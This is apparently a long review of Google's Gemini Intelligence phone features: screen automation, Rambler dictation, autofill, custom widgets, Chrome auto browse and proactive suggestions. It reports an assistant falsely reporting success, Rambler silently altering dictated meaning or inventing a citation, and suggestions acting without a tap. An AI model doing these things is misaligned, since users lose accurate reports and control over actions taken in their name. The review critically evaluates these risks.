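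Google's safety advice also undermines the case for letting tasks run in the background. On its help page, Google describes monitoring the task as the most important protection against the risks of automation, and asks people to be extra watchful whenever a mistake could be a problem. An owner who follows this advice has to watch the phone for the full nine minutes. Google also tells people not to use the feature in emergencies. In practice, automation saves the most effort on errands that are neither urgent nor important and whose results are easy to check at the end.

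### Wrong actions, interruptions and false reports

Most of the errors reviewers described were wrong items in the cart: extra items from an old order, unwanted substitutes, and a different box of Cheerios. The pause before payment gives the user a chance to catch these errors, and it worked in these tests. The user will probably notice a whole lunch added to a coffee order, but a smaller box or a delivery slot an hour too late is easier to miss, particularly if they were doing something else and have forgotten the details of their request. Google also warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity or leave out an item, and a missing item is hard to spot in a long list.

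Some of these cases are not strictly errors. If somebody asks for milk, any milk satisfies the request. But most people have a usual brand and a price they are willing to pay, and they rarely think to say so. They would apply these preferences without effort if they did the shopping themselves.

Gemini can fill such gaps by asking the user, so an interruption is not always a failure. Its questions about which airport Johnson meant and what size of tea to order were useful, and both came early, while the user was still paying attention. Choosing a flight without asking about the airline was worse than interrupting. But an assistant that asked about the brand of every grocery item would be slower and more annoying than a shopping app. Android Central suggests avoiding this by saving standing instructions in Gemini's settings, such as always to pick the cheapest Uber fare or only gluten-free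 food.

Interruptions are more disruptive when an unexpected problem stops Gemini, such as the request for Johnson's location. A user who has put the phone away may return ten minutes later expecting dinner and find that nothing has happened. Johnson's failures came mostly in the first minute or two, so it may help to watch the phone for that long. Google also counts it as a mistake when Gemini hands the user a step it can normally do itself.

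A false report of success is potentially the most harmful of the three, because it gives the owner no reason to check. Google lists it as a possible error, but Johnson, Gizmodo and 9to5Google described no clear case of it. This is partly because of the tasks they chose. A shopping task ends with a cart that the owner has to open anyway, so she can see whether Gemini did what it reported. Singh's question about Uber prices is different, because the answer is the only result and there is no checkout page to expose a misread figure. Requests to cancel a booking or change an address in an app would have the same problem. As Google extends automation beyond shopping and rides, false reports could become more common and harder to notice.

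### Anecdotes and measured success rates

About eight reviewers each tried a handful of errands, which is too few to establish how often Gemini succeeds. They used different phones, apps and software versions, and most wrote within days of getting access. Several repeated the kind of task that Google had advertised, which it had presumably tuned most carefully. Gizmodo's reviewer repeated his grocery order only three times, and the Expedia reviewer made more than 20 attempts but did not count how many worked.

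Small samples are especially weak evidence about rare and expensive mistakes. Johnson never saw Gemini place an order without permission. She doesn't say how many tests she ran, but if she ran 20, an agent that placed an unauthorized order in one of every seven tasks would still have about a 5% chance of placing none. Her experience makes frequent unauthorized orders unlikely, but her tests are too few to distinguish a rate of one in fifty from one in ten thousand, which is a large difference for a feature that millions of people might use.

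The reviews are better evidence about common problems. Testers found the feature slow on every generation of phone from March to August. The trouble with unstated preferences also recurred, with flights in July, Walmart groceries on the Pixel 11 and Blinkit groceries in November, so it is unlikely to be specific to one app.

Benchmarks can measure success over many more attempts. AndroidWorld, which researchers at Google released in 2024, sets an agent 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, such as adding an event to a calendar or recording an expense. The details of each task vary from run to run so that an agent can't just memorize the steps. After each attempt, a program checks the phone to see, for example, whether the event is in the calendar, rather than relying on the agent's own report.

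When the AndroidWorld benchmark came out, the best agent completed about 31% of the tasks and people completed about 80%. In October 2025, Google reported 69.7% for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. That score is more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. It also can't be taken as the success rate of screen automation, because Google has not named the model that the phones use.

AndroidWorld scores don't reflect much of what troubled the reviewers. The benchmark runs on a simulated phone, mostly with simple apps that have no delivery fees, sold-out products or advertisements. Its tasks specify the result exactly, whereas Gizmodo's reviewer asked for "pasta" without naming a brand. It also gives slow and fast successes the same credit, so the nine minutes Johnson's dinner took would not have lowered the score.

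A success rate for the product would have to come from real errands. The aim Brooks stated in May, that "every interaction feels seamless", is not a measurement, and Google's help page lists what can go wrong but not how often. Google is probably the only company that could calculate the rate. Its servers choose each tap, so it could count how many tasks reach the final screen, how many the owner stops, and how many stall halfway. Carts that look finished but contain the wrong items would be harder to count.

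## Rambler: dictation that rewrites what was said

Gboard's Rambler writes down Gemini's interpretation of what a person says, rather than the exact words as ordinary dictation does. It drops words, applies corrections and tidies up the rest. Like a shopping cart that Gemini has filled, the resulting text can look finished and still contain a mistake.

People don't speak the way they write. They abandon sentences partway through, repeat themselves, and say "um" while they think. A court reporter has to record all of this, but it is a nuisance in a text message.

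Rambler uses Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, according to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*. Google also offers the model to developers, who can choose between two modes. According to Google's developer guide, "verbatim" mode returns every word, including fillers and false starts. "Smart" mode removes fillers and false starts, applies the speaker's own corrections, and adds punctuation, paragraphs and lists. Rambler does much the same as smart mode and also takes spoken editing instructions.

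The following example is an illustration, not the output of a real phone. Someone in Delhi is telling her brother when she will arrive:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| What she says | "Um, so I'll, I'll reach the station at six, no wait, six thirty, aur, uh, Mummy ko bata dena." |
| Word-for-word transcript | Um so I'll I'll reach the station at six no wait six thirty aur uh Mummy ko bata dena |
| What Rambler should write | I'll reach the station at 6:30, aur Mummy ko bata dena. |

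The fillers and the repeated "I'll" are easy to remove. The corrected time is harder to handle, because the model has to recognize that "no wait" is an aside and that "six thirty" replaces "six". The same two words can also be part of the message, as in "I told him no, wait for me".

The Hindi at the end means "and let Mum know". It stays in Hindi because the speaker didn't ask for a translation, though Rambler might write it in Hindi script. Brooks gave this mix of English and Hindi as an example in May. NeuronFeed reported that most Western dictation apps had been slow to support switching languages mid-sentence.

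### Using Rambler on a Pixel 11

The owner taps a text field in any app, then the microphone with Gemini's spark icon in the top right corner of the keyboard. While she speaks, a moving waveform replaces the row of suggested words. The text appears only after she taps a check mark to finish. Li's *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time* compared this to writing a prompt for the Gemini app.

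The lack of live text takes some getting used to. Li more than once forgot to tap the check mark and waited for the text to appear, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 11’s ‘Rambler’ voice-to-text is a game-changer*. The text is delayed because the model needs the whole message before it can write the final version. In the example above, "six" looks right until the speaker says "no wait".

Google could probably still show a rough preview as the user speaks, since it already offers developers a streaming version of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe with a delay of less than a second. The rival phone maker Nothing has demonstrated a version of its Essential Voice feature that shows a word-for-word transcript during speech and then replaces it with the polished text.

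To change the text, the owner taps the microphone again and asks for a shorter message, a different tone, a corrected spelling or an emoji. In Aestumanda's *Rambler is the reason I bought a Pixel 11 Pro*, Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who campaigns for accessible technology, described using it to translate messages for his Polish carer. He dictates a message in English, starts Rambler again and says, "Make that Polish."

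Hughes, who depends heavily on voice input, could send a message by saying "send" with the earlier dictation on Pixel phones. With Rambler he has to tap the screen. That is trivial for most people, but he called it a significant regression for anyone who needs to use a phone hands-free. The older system is still available as "Standard" in Gboard's voice typing settings, but switching back to it to regain the "send" command means losing Rambler's better text.

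Another setting lets Rambler use words from the owner's Personal Dictionary, a list of names and unusual terms saved in Gboard. Sources disagree about whether Rambler also learns new words by itself. In August, Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) reported that a test version of Gboard had a separate "Rambler Dictionary" for words learned from voice typing. Hughes listed this dictionary among the features he had. But on 5 November, Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) wrote in *Gboard beta hints at a smarter Rambler that learns your words* that Rambler could not save corrections or learn vocabulary over time.

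Perhaps Google released the menu before the function behind it worked. In a newer test version, Rao and AssembleDebug found unfinished settings that would remember corrected words, recognize contacts' names, and let the phone's owner import or export a list of corrections.

### Cloud, offline mode and the usage limit

Rambler depends on Google's cloud models for its polished text. When the phone has a poor connection or none, Rambler switches to offline models, which still provide basic punctuation, capital letters and some cleanup. They don't offer what Google's help page calls "advanced stylistic rewrites and complex conversational voice editing", so the owner can't, for instance, ask for a more professional tone.

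The help page doesn't make clear whether offline mode removes filler words. Android Authority's *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026) describes the mode as effectively the offline voice typing of earlier Pixels and presumes that it no longer removes fillers and pauses. That is a guess, and "cleanup" could include removing an "um" or two. Corrections are a bigger worry. If the woman in Delhi dictates her message in a tunnel with no connection, her brother may receive both the original and the corrected time and have to work out which one she meant.

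Google confirmed to Android Authority that Rambler also switches to offline mode, even with a perfect connection, once someone reaches a usage limit. Google has not published that limit, whereas screen automation started with a stated number of requests per day. According to the small print in Google's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*, some Gboard features may require a subscription for higher usage.

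An occasional user may never notice the limit, but Hughes pointed out that it matters far more to someone whose voice is central to how they communicate and work. Such a person is the most likely to reach the limit and can't plan around it without knowing what it is.

The label "on-device" fits only Rambler's fallback, not Rambler as Google advertises it. Siddiqui (2026), in *Missing Gboard's Rambler on your Pixel 10?*, wrote in November that Rambler uses "on-device AI" to polish speech, which contradicts Google's help page.

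The confusion is understandable, because Rambler also needs software on the phone. When Rambler reached the Pixel 10 that month, some owners saw it only after updating AICore, the Android service that stores and runs Google's small on-device models. AICore may supply the offline mode, which would explain why Rambler needs it even though the polished text comes from the cloud.

An unofficial experiment also suggests that the newest phone hardware isn't essential. Pathak (2026), in *How to add the Pixel 11's Rambler feature to your Android phone*, used Rambler on a Pixel 9a by installing PixelBoard, an independent developer's modified version of Gboard. The polished text appeared a second or two after he tapped "Done". An older, cheaper phone can do this easily if it mainly sends off a recording and displays the text that comes back.

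### What happens to the voice and the text

Brooks promised in May that Rambler uses audio only to transcribe in real time and does not store it. She also promised that the keyboard would clearly show when Rambler is on, which it does with a waveform. The owner's voice presumably still goes to Google's servers each time, because Gemini 3.5 Transcribe works directly from sound and the polished version needs the cloud.

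Brooks's promise covers the audio but doesn't mention the text. For Gboard's older dictation, Google's *Use advanced voice typing features* also addresses text, saying it stays on the phone unless the owner uses the "Fix it" function or asks for detailed edits. Rambler can't follow that rule when a cloud model writes the text.

Rambler can also edit text that was in the field before the owner started speaking, so the model has to process at least some of that text. Someone who uses Rambler to add a sentence to a private document could be sending Google other parts of the document.

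Gboard also has a separate, voluntary program for improving dictation. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Google stores the audio snippets that people agree to donate. The page covers Gboard in general and doesn't mention Rambler when it describes the program, but anyone relying on Brooks's promise may want to check whether they once agreed to donate.

### How accurate is it?

The published figures are for the model, and they measure how well it recognizes words. The usual measure is the word error rate. A tester compares the model's text with a correct transcript and counts the words that the model replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). The rate is the sum of these divided by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

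WER = (S + D + I) / N

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, measured an average error rate of 2.6% for recorded audio and 4.0% for live audio. At 2.6%, a 150-word message would contain about four errors. Google reports error rates of about 5.0% for recorded audio and 5.5% for live audio on FLEURS, a test that covers many languages.

These are good figures, but they don't measure how well Rambler rewrites a message, because every deliberate edit counts as an error. In an example from the developer guide, a speaker wants to invite "Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol" to a meeting. The smart version correctly leaves out seven of the 18 spoken words, including "um", "uh" and Alice's name. Compared with a word-for-word transcript, it has an error rate of 7/18, or 39%. A version that changed "Carol" to "Karen" and kept everything else, including every "um", would have an error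 rate of only 1/18, but it would invite the wrong person.

The evidence on Rambler itself comes from people who used it for ordinary writing. Hughes uses it to send each of his parents a WhatsApp message every morning and evening. He found the messages close to perfect almost every time, although he usually dictated through a nasal ventilation mask. The 9to5Google reviewer reported a higher success rate than with anything else he had tried, but said Rambler occasionally got a message badly wrong. Pathak, who describes his Indian accent as slightly thick, had trouble only with brand names such as "Pixel 9a" and "Rambler", which he had to pronounce carefully.

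Ordinary owners seem to like it as well. Droid Life (2026) collected comments from several who were surprised that Rambler was their favorite new feature of the Pixel 11, including one who now dictates everything. People who post about a new phone aren't a random sample, but reviewers were seldom this positive about screen automation.

Rambler did worse with long documents. In Tom's Guide's *I wrote and edited this article with Pixel 11's 'Rambler' dictation feature*, the reviewer praised the clarity and automatic punctuation, but Rambler misheard his accent in places, writing "are there" for "other". Spoken edits were inconsistent, and one attempt deleted several paragraphs without him noticing for some time. He recovered them with undo in Google Docs, but thought he could have lost about an hour of work. He concluded that Rambler is better suited to smaller blocks of text.

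A research tool also called Rambler handles long texts differently. *Rambler in the Wild* (2025) describes a tool that also uses a language model to clean up speech but keeps each recording as a separate block. The writer can replace a block by speaking it again. This seems a safer design for an article, since a misunderstood re-recording would damage only that block.

### When a fluent rewrite changes the meaning

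Brunelle makes the most serious objection to Rambler in *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, that it can change what a person is saying without the person noticing. He dictates rough notes for his writing while walking his dog. One note ended with "Provide citations." Rambler changed this to "Please provide citations for this information." On a second attempt, it wrote "(Smith, 2023)", a reference to a work he had never mentioned.

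In another note, he reminded himself to calculate how long he had been using GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. Rambler wrote that he had been running it "for about two years now", but it had been 14 months. When he told himself to expand on a point about the missing live preview, Rambler wrote the argument for him.

Brunelle's notes were unusually hard for Rambler because he phrased them as instructions, and Rambler accepts spoken instructions. A human secretary who heard "provide citations" could ask whether to type the words or find the citations, but Rambler has to guess. The same problem can arise with everyday messages. "Make this sound more professional" is one of the requests Google suggests for Rambler, but a manager might well want to send those words to a colleague about a draft.

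Brunelle thought his own examples were easy to spot and worried more about subtle changes. The developer guide contains one such change, in an example that Google presents as a success. A speaker proposes meeting "Wednesday at two", and smart mode writes "Wednesday at 2:00 PM", adding a "PM" the speaker never said. That is a sensible guess for an office meeting, but a nurse on the night shift might mean two in the morning.

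Older dictation makes plenty of mistakes, but many are obvious, such as "are there" in place of "other". A wrong time in a well-punctuated sentence doesn't look like a mistake. The sender may overlook it because she remembers what she meant, and the recipient has no way to know it's wrong.

Rambler puts the text in the field without sending it, so the owner can read it first, and Google tells her in the small print to check it. She can also switch to Standard for anything that needs her exact words. Checking works well for a short message, and Hughes does this: he reads the message through and often sends it unchanged.

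Checking the text becomes a weaker safeguard as people come to trust Rambler. The 9to5Google reviewer finds it invaluable when driving because he no longer has to wait for a stoplight to check the dictation for errors. Drivers shouldn't be reading messages, but this means some of Rambler's most satisfied users have stopped making the check that is supposed to protect them. Checking also takes time, especially for long texts.

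Nobody knows how often Rambler changes the meaning of an ordinary message. Brunelle chose his examples because they were bad. The satisfied reviewers don't report comparing the text with a recording, so they could have missed small changes. A useful test would have people dictate a few hundred everyday messages with known times, names and negatives, and count how many of those details come out wrong. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to use Rambler for chat and to reread any message that includes a date or a dose.

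Brunelle's other complaint is that everyone who uses Rambler gives up some control over how they communicate, although he accepts that it could help people who are writing across a language barrier. Brooks had promised messages that sound "exactly like you — only more polished", but those two aims conflict for someone who isn't polished.

### Wispr Flow and AI Edge Eloquent

Rambler competes with dozens of other apps that transcribe and format speech, from free ones to subscriptions at $10 a month, according to Pathak. Wispr Flow, from an American startup, is among the best known. It also removes fillers and follows corrections using cloud models, and it works on computers as well as phones. Its makers have to persuade people to install a separate app, whereas Gboard users can open Rambler with a microphone button they already know. The Tom's Guide reviewer called Rambler a huge improvement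 on the free dictation in iOS 27 and older versions of Gboard, but suspected that paid apps were better.

A more revealing comparison is Google's own AI Edge Eloquent, which Google released only for the iPhone in April 2026, a month before it announced Rambler. According to Android Authority's *Gboard is learning to turn your stream-of-consciousness rambling into polished text* (2026), Eloquent cleans up transcribed text with models that run on the phone.

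So Google had already shown that a phone can do at least part of this work without a data center. Rambler probably needs the larger cloud models for harder tasks, such as changing the tone of a message or following a vague request for an edit. Removing "um" is a simpler task. If Android Authority is right that Rambler stops doing even that offline, Google could improve the offline mode considerably with technology it already has.

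## Form filling, custom widgets, web browsing and suggestions

The remaining features of Gemini Intelligence do smaller jobs than filling a shopping cart or rewriting a message, and most leave the last step to the user. Form filling and custom widgets put information on the screen, while Magic Cue and its successors suggest actions. Only auto browse, in Chrome, carries out a whole task.

### Autofill with Personal Intelligence

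Autofill with Google can already enter a saved passport number when someone checks in for an international flight on their phone. *Chrome is bringing advanced autofill capabilities to your phone with Google Wallet*, a Google announcement reposted by TaxHeal, lists passport details and driver's licenses among the data that Chrome can take from Google Wallet, the company's app for cards and documents.

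Gemini is meant to fill in forms using details that a user never saved for that purpose. For example, if a user has a photo of their passport in Google Photos, Gemini could read the passport number from it and enter it in the form. Brooks promised in May that this would work across apps as well as in Chrome.

The data comes through Personal Intelligence, a Gemini setting that lets the assistant use information from the owner's other Google apps, such as Gmail and Photos. It is off by default, and the owner picks which apps to connect, according to BGR's *Gemini's New Personal Intelligence Gives Android The Assistant iPhone Keeps Promising*. Autofill also stays separate from Gemini until she connects the two, and she can disconnect them in the settings.

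A test version of Chrome shows how this might work. Android Authority described a function in it called Find and Fill with Gemini. When the function is on, the user types "@@" in a text field, and Gemini searches apps such as Gmail and Photos for the missing detail. Android Authority did not know when the function would reach the regular version of Chrome.

A search like this can turn up the wrong passport, because the owner may also have photographed her old one or her son's, and any of the three numbers would look plausible in the form. With Google Wallet, she chose the document herself when she saved it. Brooks promised only that the feature would fill in fields, so the owner presumably still submits the form and can check the number against the passport first. Checking a passport number may take nearly as long as typing it, so the feature probably saves more time on details that are tedious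 to look up but harmless to get wrong.

The error rate for form filling is unknown. 9to5Google's Pixel 11 Pro review covers several Gemini Intelligence features but doesn't mention form filling.

### Create My Widget

Brooks called Create My Widget Google's first step in "generative UI". A user interface (UI) is everything on a screen that a person reads or touches. Designers normally lay it out in advance, and all of an app's customers get much the same one. With generative UI, an AI model creates a layout for one person when they ask for it.

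Users can describe a widget, and Gemini builds it for their home screen. Brooks gave the example of a cyclist who asks for a weather widget that shows only wind speed and rain. Brooks also described a widget that suggests three high-protein recipes every week, so a widget can contain text that Gemini writes as well as figures it looks up.

The custom widgets are built on RemoteCompose, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). RemoteCompose lets one program describe a layout that another program draws, so Gemini presumably doesn't have to write and install a new app for every widget.

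To make a custom widget on a Pixel, the user holds down an empty spot on the home screen, taps "Widgets" and then "Create", and types a description or starts from a suggestion. Gemini shows a live preview, which the user can change with another request before adding the widget. *How To Create Custom Widgets For Your Pixel* (Bonnett, 2026) notes that some widgets need permission to use data from the phone or its apps.

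*I built these 5 widgets with Create My Widget* (Snyder, 2026) is the fullest test of the feature. Snyder follows college basketball at St. John's University and had never found an Android app with a widget for a single school. He asked for the latest St. John's scores, updated daily, and in about half a minute had several working widgets to choose from. When he asked for team headlines as well, Gemini added them. The feature seems most useful for widgets like these, which developers have little reason to build because so few people would use them.

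His Christmas countdown also worked, but Gemini would not use one of his photos as the background. He doubted that people who already use widget-making apps would switch without that option.

During setup, users choose whether widgets can use only the web and their location, or also their Google apps and Gemini data. Snyder chose the second option for a widget that finds flights in his Gmail. He had no upcoming trips, and the widget found his most recent one. Tapping the flight opened the confirmation email instead of a page with the flight's current status. He didn't consider the widget a replacement for a proper flight-tracking app.

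All of these widgets display information, and a tap at most opens a page or an email, but they can still mislead. Snyder could easily check a basketball score or the number of days until Christmas, but Google's own examples include a monthly spending tracker, which Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10* (2026) lists among the widgets that can draw on Gmail, Calendar and Search. If such a tracker adds up emailed receipts, it will miss cash purchases, and the total will look just as precise.

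*This is how Google's 'Create My Widget' app will work on Android* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in late September that Google had listed the app in its Play Store, after months with little news. It launched on Googlebook laptops in October and began reaching Pixel phones in November, but Snyder had to join a test program to get it on his Pixel 11. On Pixels it works only in English, for adults in five countries.

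Bonnett adds that some requests count more heavily towards the owner's Gemini usage and that certain widgets may need a paid plan. This suggests that Google builds the widgets in its data centers, although the finished widget is on the phone.

### Gemini in Chrome and auto browse

Gemini in Chrome is an assistant that helps the phone's owner with the web page she is reading. Tapping an icon beside the address bar opens a panel at the bottom of the screen, where she can ask for a summary or an explanation of a difficult passage. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome and auto browse roll out on Android*, Chrome can send the current page to Gemini along with her question, and she can turn this off in the settings.

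It can also compare information across websites, such as the cancellation terms of two hotels. If she connects her Google apps, it can, at her request, search Gmail, put an event in her calendar or copy a recipe's ingredients into Google Keep, the company's note-taking app. Apart from these small actions, it produces text, or pictures if she wants them. Google's *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* suggests asking it to furnish a photo of an empty apartment.

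Auto browse does chores on websites. Desktop Chrome has had it since January, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome for Android adding full Gemini integration and auto browse* (2026). In Google's main example, someone going to a comedy show has forgotten to reserve parking. Gemini takes the event details from the ticket confirmation and finds a space through SpotHero, a parking service. In another example, Gemini changes a standing order at Chewy, a pet-supplies shop, from puppy food to dog food.

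Auto browse resembles screen automation. The main difference is that screen automation needs an installed app that is on Google's list, while auto browse works on websites in Chrome, so the owner doesn't need to install anything. If a dentist takes bookings through a web form and has no app, screen automation can't make the appointment, but auto browse is well suited to it.

Using a website also has a drawback: it may ask for a password again, which would interrupt the task, while people tend to stay signed in to the apps on their phones. But a browser can read a web page's text and labeled buttons directly, so an agent there doesn't have to rely entirely on pictures of the screen. Google has not explained how much auto browse uses this method.

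As with screen automation, much of the processing probably happens in the cloud. Google built the Chrome features on Gemini 3.1, which in May it called its most intelligent model. Auto browse uses cloud models, according to AI Directory, a site that summarizes AI news.

Google's wording about when auto browse asks for confirmation has become looser. In May, Google said the feature was designed to ask before "sensitive tasks, like making purchases or posting on social media". On 18 August, Dsilva (2026) wrote in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that it would ask before "some sensitive tasks", without giving examples. The shorter post may have left out the detail, but Dsilva doesn't promise that auto browse will ask before every sensitive task. Dsilva also mentioned training against hostile instructions hidden in web pages.

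By that date Gemini in Chrome was available to all Android users in the United States. It needs only 4 GB of memory, according to Techlomedia (2026), so it works on many phones that will never get the rest of Gemini Intelligence. Auto browse requires a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription, but screen automation came with a free daily allowance. An American with a suitable phone and no subscription could therefore have Gemini order a ride in the Uber app but not reserve a parking space on a website.

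### Magic Cue and proactive suggestions

Unlike the other features, Magic Cue offers help before the owner asks. Google introduced it with the Pixel 10 in 2025. If a friend texts to ask when the owner's flight lands, the time appears in the chat, ready to send. If the owner calls a shop about a return, the phone displays the order number.

To do this, the phone must already know about the flight. According to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*, Magic Cue processes new data while the phone is charging, and suggestions can start 24 hours after setup. The owner chooses which apps Magic Cue can use and whether it can also use recent screen activity. Pressing and holding a suggestion shows where it came from. Processing happens on the phone or in the cloud, in what Google describes as a secure, isolated environment.

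The Pixel 11 brought an expanded version called Proactive Assistance in August. It can use the screen, notifications, location and the apps the owner selects (Keverenge, 2026, *One of the Pixel 11’s exclusive features is already showing up*). At a shop, for example, it can bring up the owner's loyalty card. In Google Messages, it can show a restaurant's Maps listing when someone suggests dinner there, or a calendar prompt when a friend asks about next Friday (Sood, 2026, *The Pixel 11 series is getting its own taste of Gemini Intelligence*).

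Some suggestions offer to start a task, and Google calls these Proactive Gemini Actions. According to HotHardware's *Google Pixel 11 Series Review*, Gemini may offer inside a chat to book a restaurant, order groceries from a to-do list or compare products. *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google added two more on 10 November for the Pixel 10 and Pixel 11. One adds groceries mentioned in a conversation to a shopping list in Google Keep. The other summarizes a passage of text, but the owner has to select the passage and choose the summary from a menu, so it is less proactive than its name suggests.

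### Does Gemini act only on command?

Brooks wrote in May, when describing screen automation, that "Gemini only acts on your command". That doesn't quite fit a phone that reads a chat and offers a restaurant booking without being asked.

Google's security post mostly resolves this by treating Magic Cue as a "proactive" feature, separate from tasks that the owner starts. With proactive features, she uses settings, permission screens or taps on suggestions to decide what to share. A flight time reaches her friend only if she taps it. A suggested dinner reservation also becomes a task only after she taps it, and that tap counts as the command.

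The promise covers Gemini's actions that affect the outside world, but not the reading and analysis that come first. These run in the background once the owner has switched the feature on. Android Authority reported that the Pixel 11 asks owners to switch it on during setup, when many people tap through one screen after another. An owner may have agreed months before the first suggestion appears.

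Tapping a suggestion is also a weaker command than making a spoken request, because the user accepts details that Gemini took from a conversation instead of specifying them. Someone who taps a suggestion to book a table at seven may not notice that a friend later changed the plan to eight. Google asks Magic Cue users to review suggested actions, especially changes to contacts, invoices or appointments.

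The grocery list is the least clear case. Keverenge writes that Gemini can send the items "straight to" Google Keep. If it does this without a tap from the user, it is acting on its own, although an unwanted item on a shopping list does little harm.

### What reviewers made of the suggestions

The reviews disagree sharply. After a week with the Pixel 11 Pro, 9to5Google's reviewer considered Proactive Assistance a real improvement on Magic Cue. Tapping a suggestion now usually opens a small panel with more context. When someone asks if he is free, the panel shows him that part of his calendar so he can check that Gemini has read it correctly. It also lets him choose what to share.

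Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 Pro should be a disappointment* (2026) found the feature "genuinely useful not once" in about three weeks. Many suggestions appeared only in Google Messages or the Phone app, and only when a text contained a specific date and time. The few that appeared didn't help. The reviewer already knew which restaurant he and his partner were going to and didn't need a summary of it. Android Central's reviewer also noticed nothing of note from the feature, and had felt the same about Magic Cue.

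These accounts are compatible, since the first mainly praises how a suggestion looks once it appears, while the other two complain that useful ones rarely appear. People who chat mostly outside Google Messages will probably see even fewer. Suggestions may work better when Gemini has little to infer. 9to5Google's reviewer preferred the one-tap address in ride apps to screen automation, and in that case he had just looked the place up.

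Google appears to be settling on the newer version, Proactive Assistance. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google gets ready to kill off Pixel 10 Magic Cue*, found unreleased notices in Google's software announcing that Magic Cue will end in December 2027. Owners who turn on Proactive Assistance before then can't go back to Magic Cue. In the United Kingdom, however, the Pixel 11 has Magic Cue and not Proactive Assistance, which the reporters think is probably because of privacy law. Unless Google keeps Magic Cue or brings Proactive Assistance to the United Kingdom, British owners will have neither feature after 2027.

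## Which phones qualify, and when the features arrived

The available features depend partly on where the owner lives, but usually more on the phone. In May, Google listed eight requirements for Gemini Intelligence in a footnote on its web page, and most Android phones fail to meet at least one. By 24 August, Google's page for India had a shorter version of the list.

| Requirement in May | What it means | India page in August |
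|---|---|---|
| AICore with Gemini Nano v3 or later | The phone can run a recent version of Google's small local model | No version number |
| Latest media performance | Spatial audio, low-light and HDR imaging, yearly graphics updates for games | Same, without the details |
| 12 GB of memory or more | Working memory (RAM), not storage | Same |
| Qualified system on a chip | A "flagship chip" | Same, without "flagship chip" |
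| Quality in the field | Meets targets such as a maximum crash rate, with stricter enforcement in 2027 | Same, without the crash-rate example |
| Quality at launch | Passes a test suite on Android 17 or later | Same |
| Operating system | Five Android upgrades, plus two security technologies called AVF and pKVM | Missing |
| Security | Six years of updates, at least quarterly | Missing |

The 12 GB minimum is high compared with the 8 GB Apple requires for Apple Intelligence, its own set of AI features, according to Thurrott's *Google Details Strict Hardware Requirements for Gemini Intelligence on Android*. Google doesn't name the chips that count as flagships. In *Gemini Intelligence with high hardware requirements for smartphones*, heise assumed that they are the top models from Qualcomm and MediaTek and Google's own recent Tensor chips.

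AVF and pKVM let a phone run software in an isolated virtual machine whose memory the rest of Android can't read. This protects data only while it is on the phone. A feature can still send data to Google, so AVF and pKVM don't guarantee that the phone processes the information only locally, contrary to heise's interpretation.

Only the requirements for Nano, memory and the chip are about running AI models. Most of the others, such as spatial audio, few crashes and years of updates, are about the phone's general quality.

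The shorter footnote in August may not mean Google had relaxed its rules. Li reported in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* on 27 August that Google had removed "Nano v3 or greater" from its main page after May and had recently put it back. On 24 August, the India page lacked those words, so either the pages differed by country or Google was still editing them. Every version included the 12 GB minimum.

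### The Pixel 9 and the Galaxy Z Fold 7

The memory requirement excludes most cheap and mid-range phones, including Google's A-series, which has 8 GB according to heise. Google's older, more expensive Pixel 7 Pro, Pixel 8 Pro and Pixel 9 series have enough memory, but Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence requirements mean most Android phones are going to miss out* (2026) found that the Nano requirement excluded them too.

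Google's website for developers listed which phones could use which version of Nano. 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence has high Android spec requirements, likely won’t support Pixel 9* published both lists on 15 May. These are some of the phones on them:

| Maker | Nano v3 | Nano v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pixel 10 series | Pixel 9 series |
| Samsung | Galaxy S26, S26+, S26 Ultra | Galaxy Z Fold 7, Z TriFold |
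| OnePlus | 15, 15R | 13, 13s |
| Honor | Magic 8 Pro | Magic 7 Pro, Magic V5 |
| Oppo | Find X8, Find X9 | Find N5 |
| Motorola | Signature | Razr 60 Ultra |
| Xiaomi | None | 17, 17 Ultra |

9to5Google attributed the exclusion of the Galaxy Z Fold 7, then Samsung's current large foldable, to this one requirement. According to SamMobile (2026), the three Galaxy S26 models were the only Samsung phones that qualified. TechRadar's *Gemini Intelligence hardware requirements revealed* also said the Galaxy S25 series would probably not qualify.

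The lists didn't simply follow a phone's age or price. Xiaomi's 17 Ultra, an expensive phone from 2026, was on Nano v2, while Oppo's Find X8, from 2024, was on v3. 9to5Google added that the lists cover the Prompt API, which other companies' apps use to send requests to Nano. The lists therefore don't prove that a phone can't run the newer model, and both 9to5Google and TechRadar thought a software update might change a phone's status.

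No such update appears to have made the Pixel 9 or the Galaxy Z Fold 7 eligible. Google's announcements through the end of November did not extend Gemini Intelligence to either phone, so the pessimistic reading in May has been right so far.

Being on the v3 list didn't guarantee that a phone would get the features either. Motorola's Signature was on it in May, but the company's first Gemini Intelligence phone is a newer model, the Signature 27. The OnePlus 15 and Honor Magic 8 Pro were also on it, but Google has not announced the features for them.

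### How much memory the Pixel 11 has

Rumors in May said the base Pixel 11 would have only 8 GB of memory, too little to qualify for Gemini Intelligence. A leak on 12 August, hours before the launch, indicated that it would have 12 GB (Grumiaux, 2026, *Le Pixel 11 de base devait perdre de la RAM*). That is consistent with Google's decision to put Gemini Intelligence on the whole Pixel 11 series.

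The base version of the Pixel 11 Pro has 12 GB of memory, down from 16 GB in the previous model, so it only just meets the requirement.

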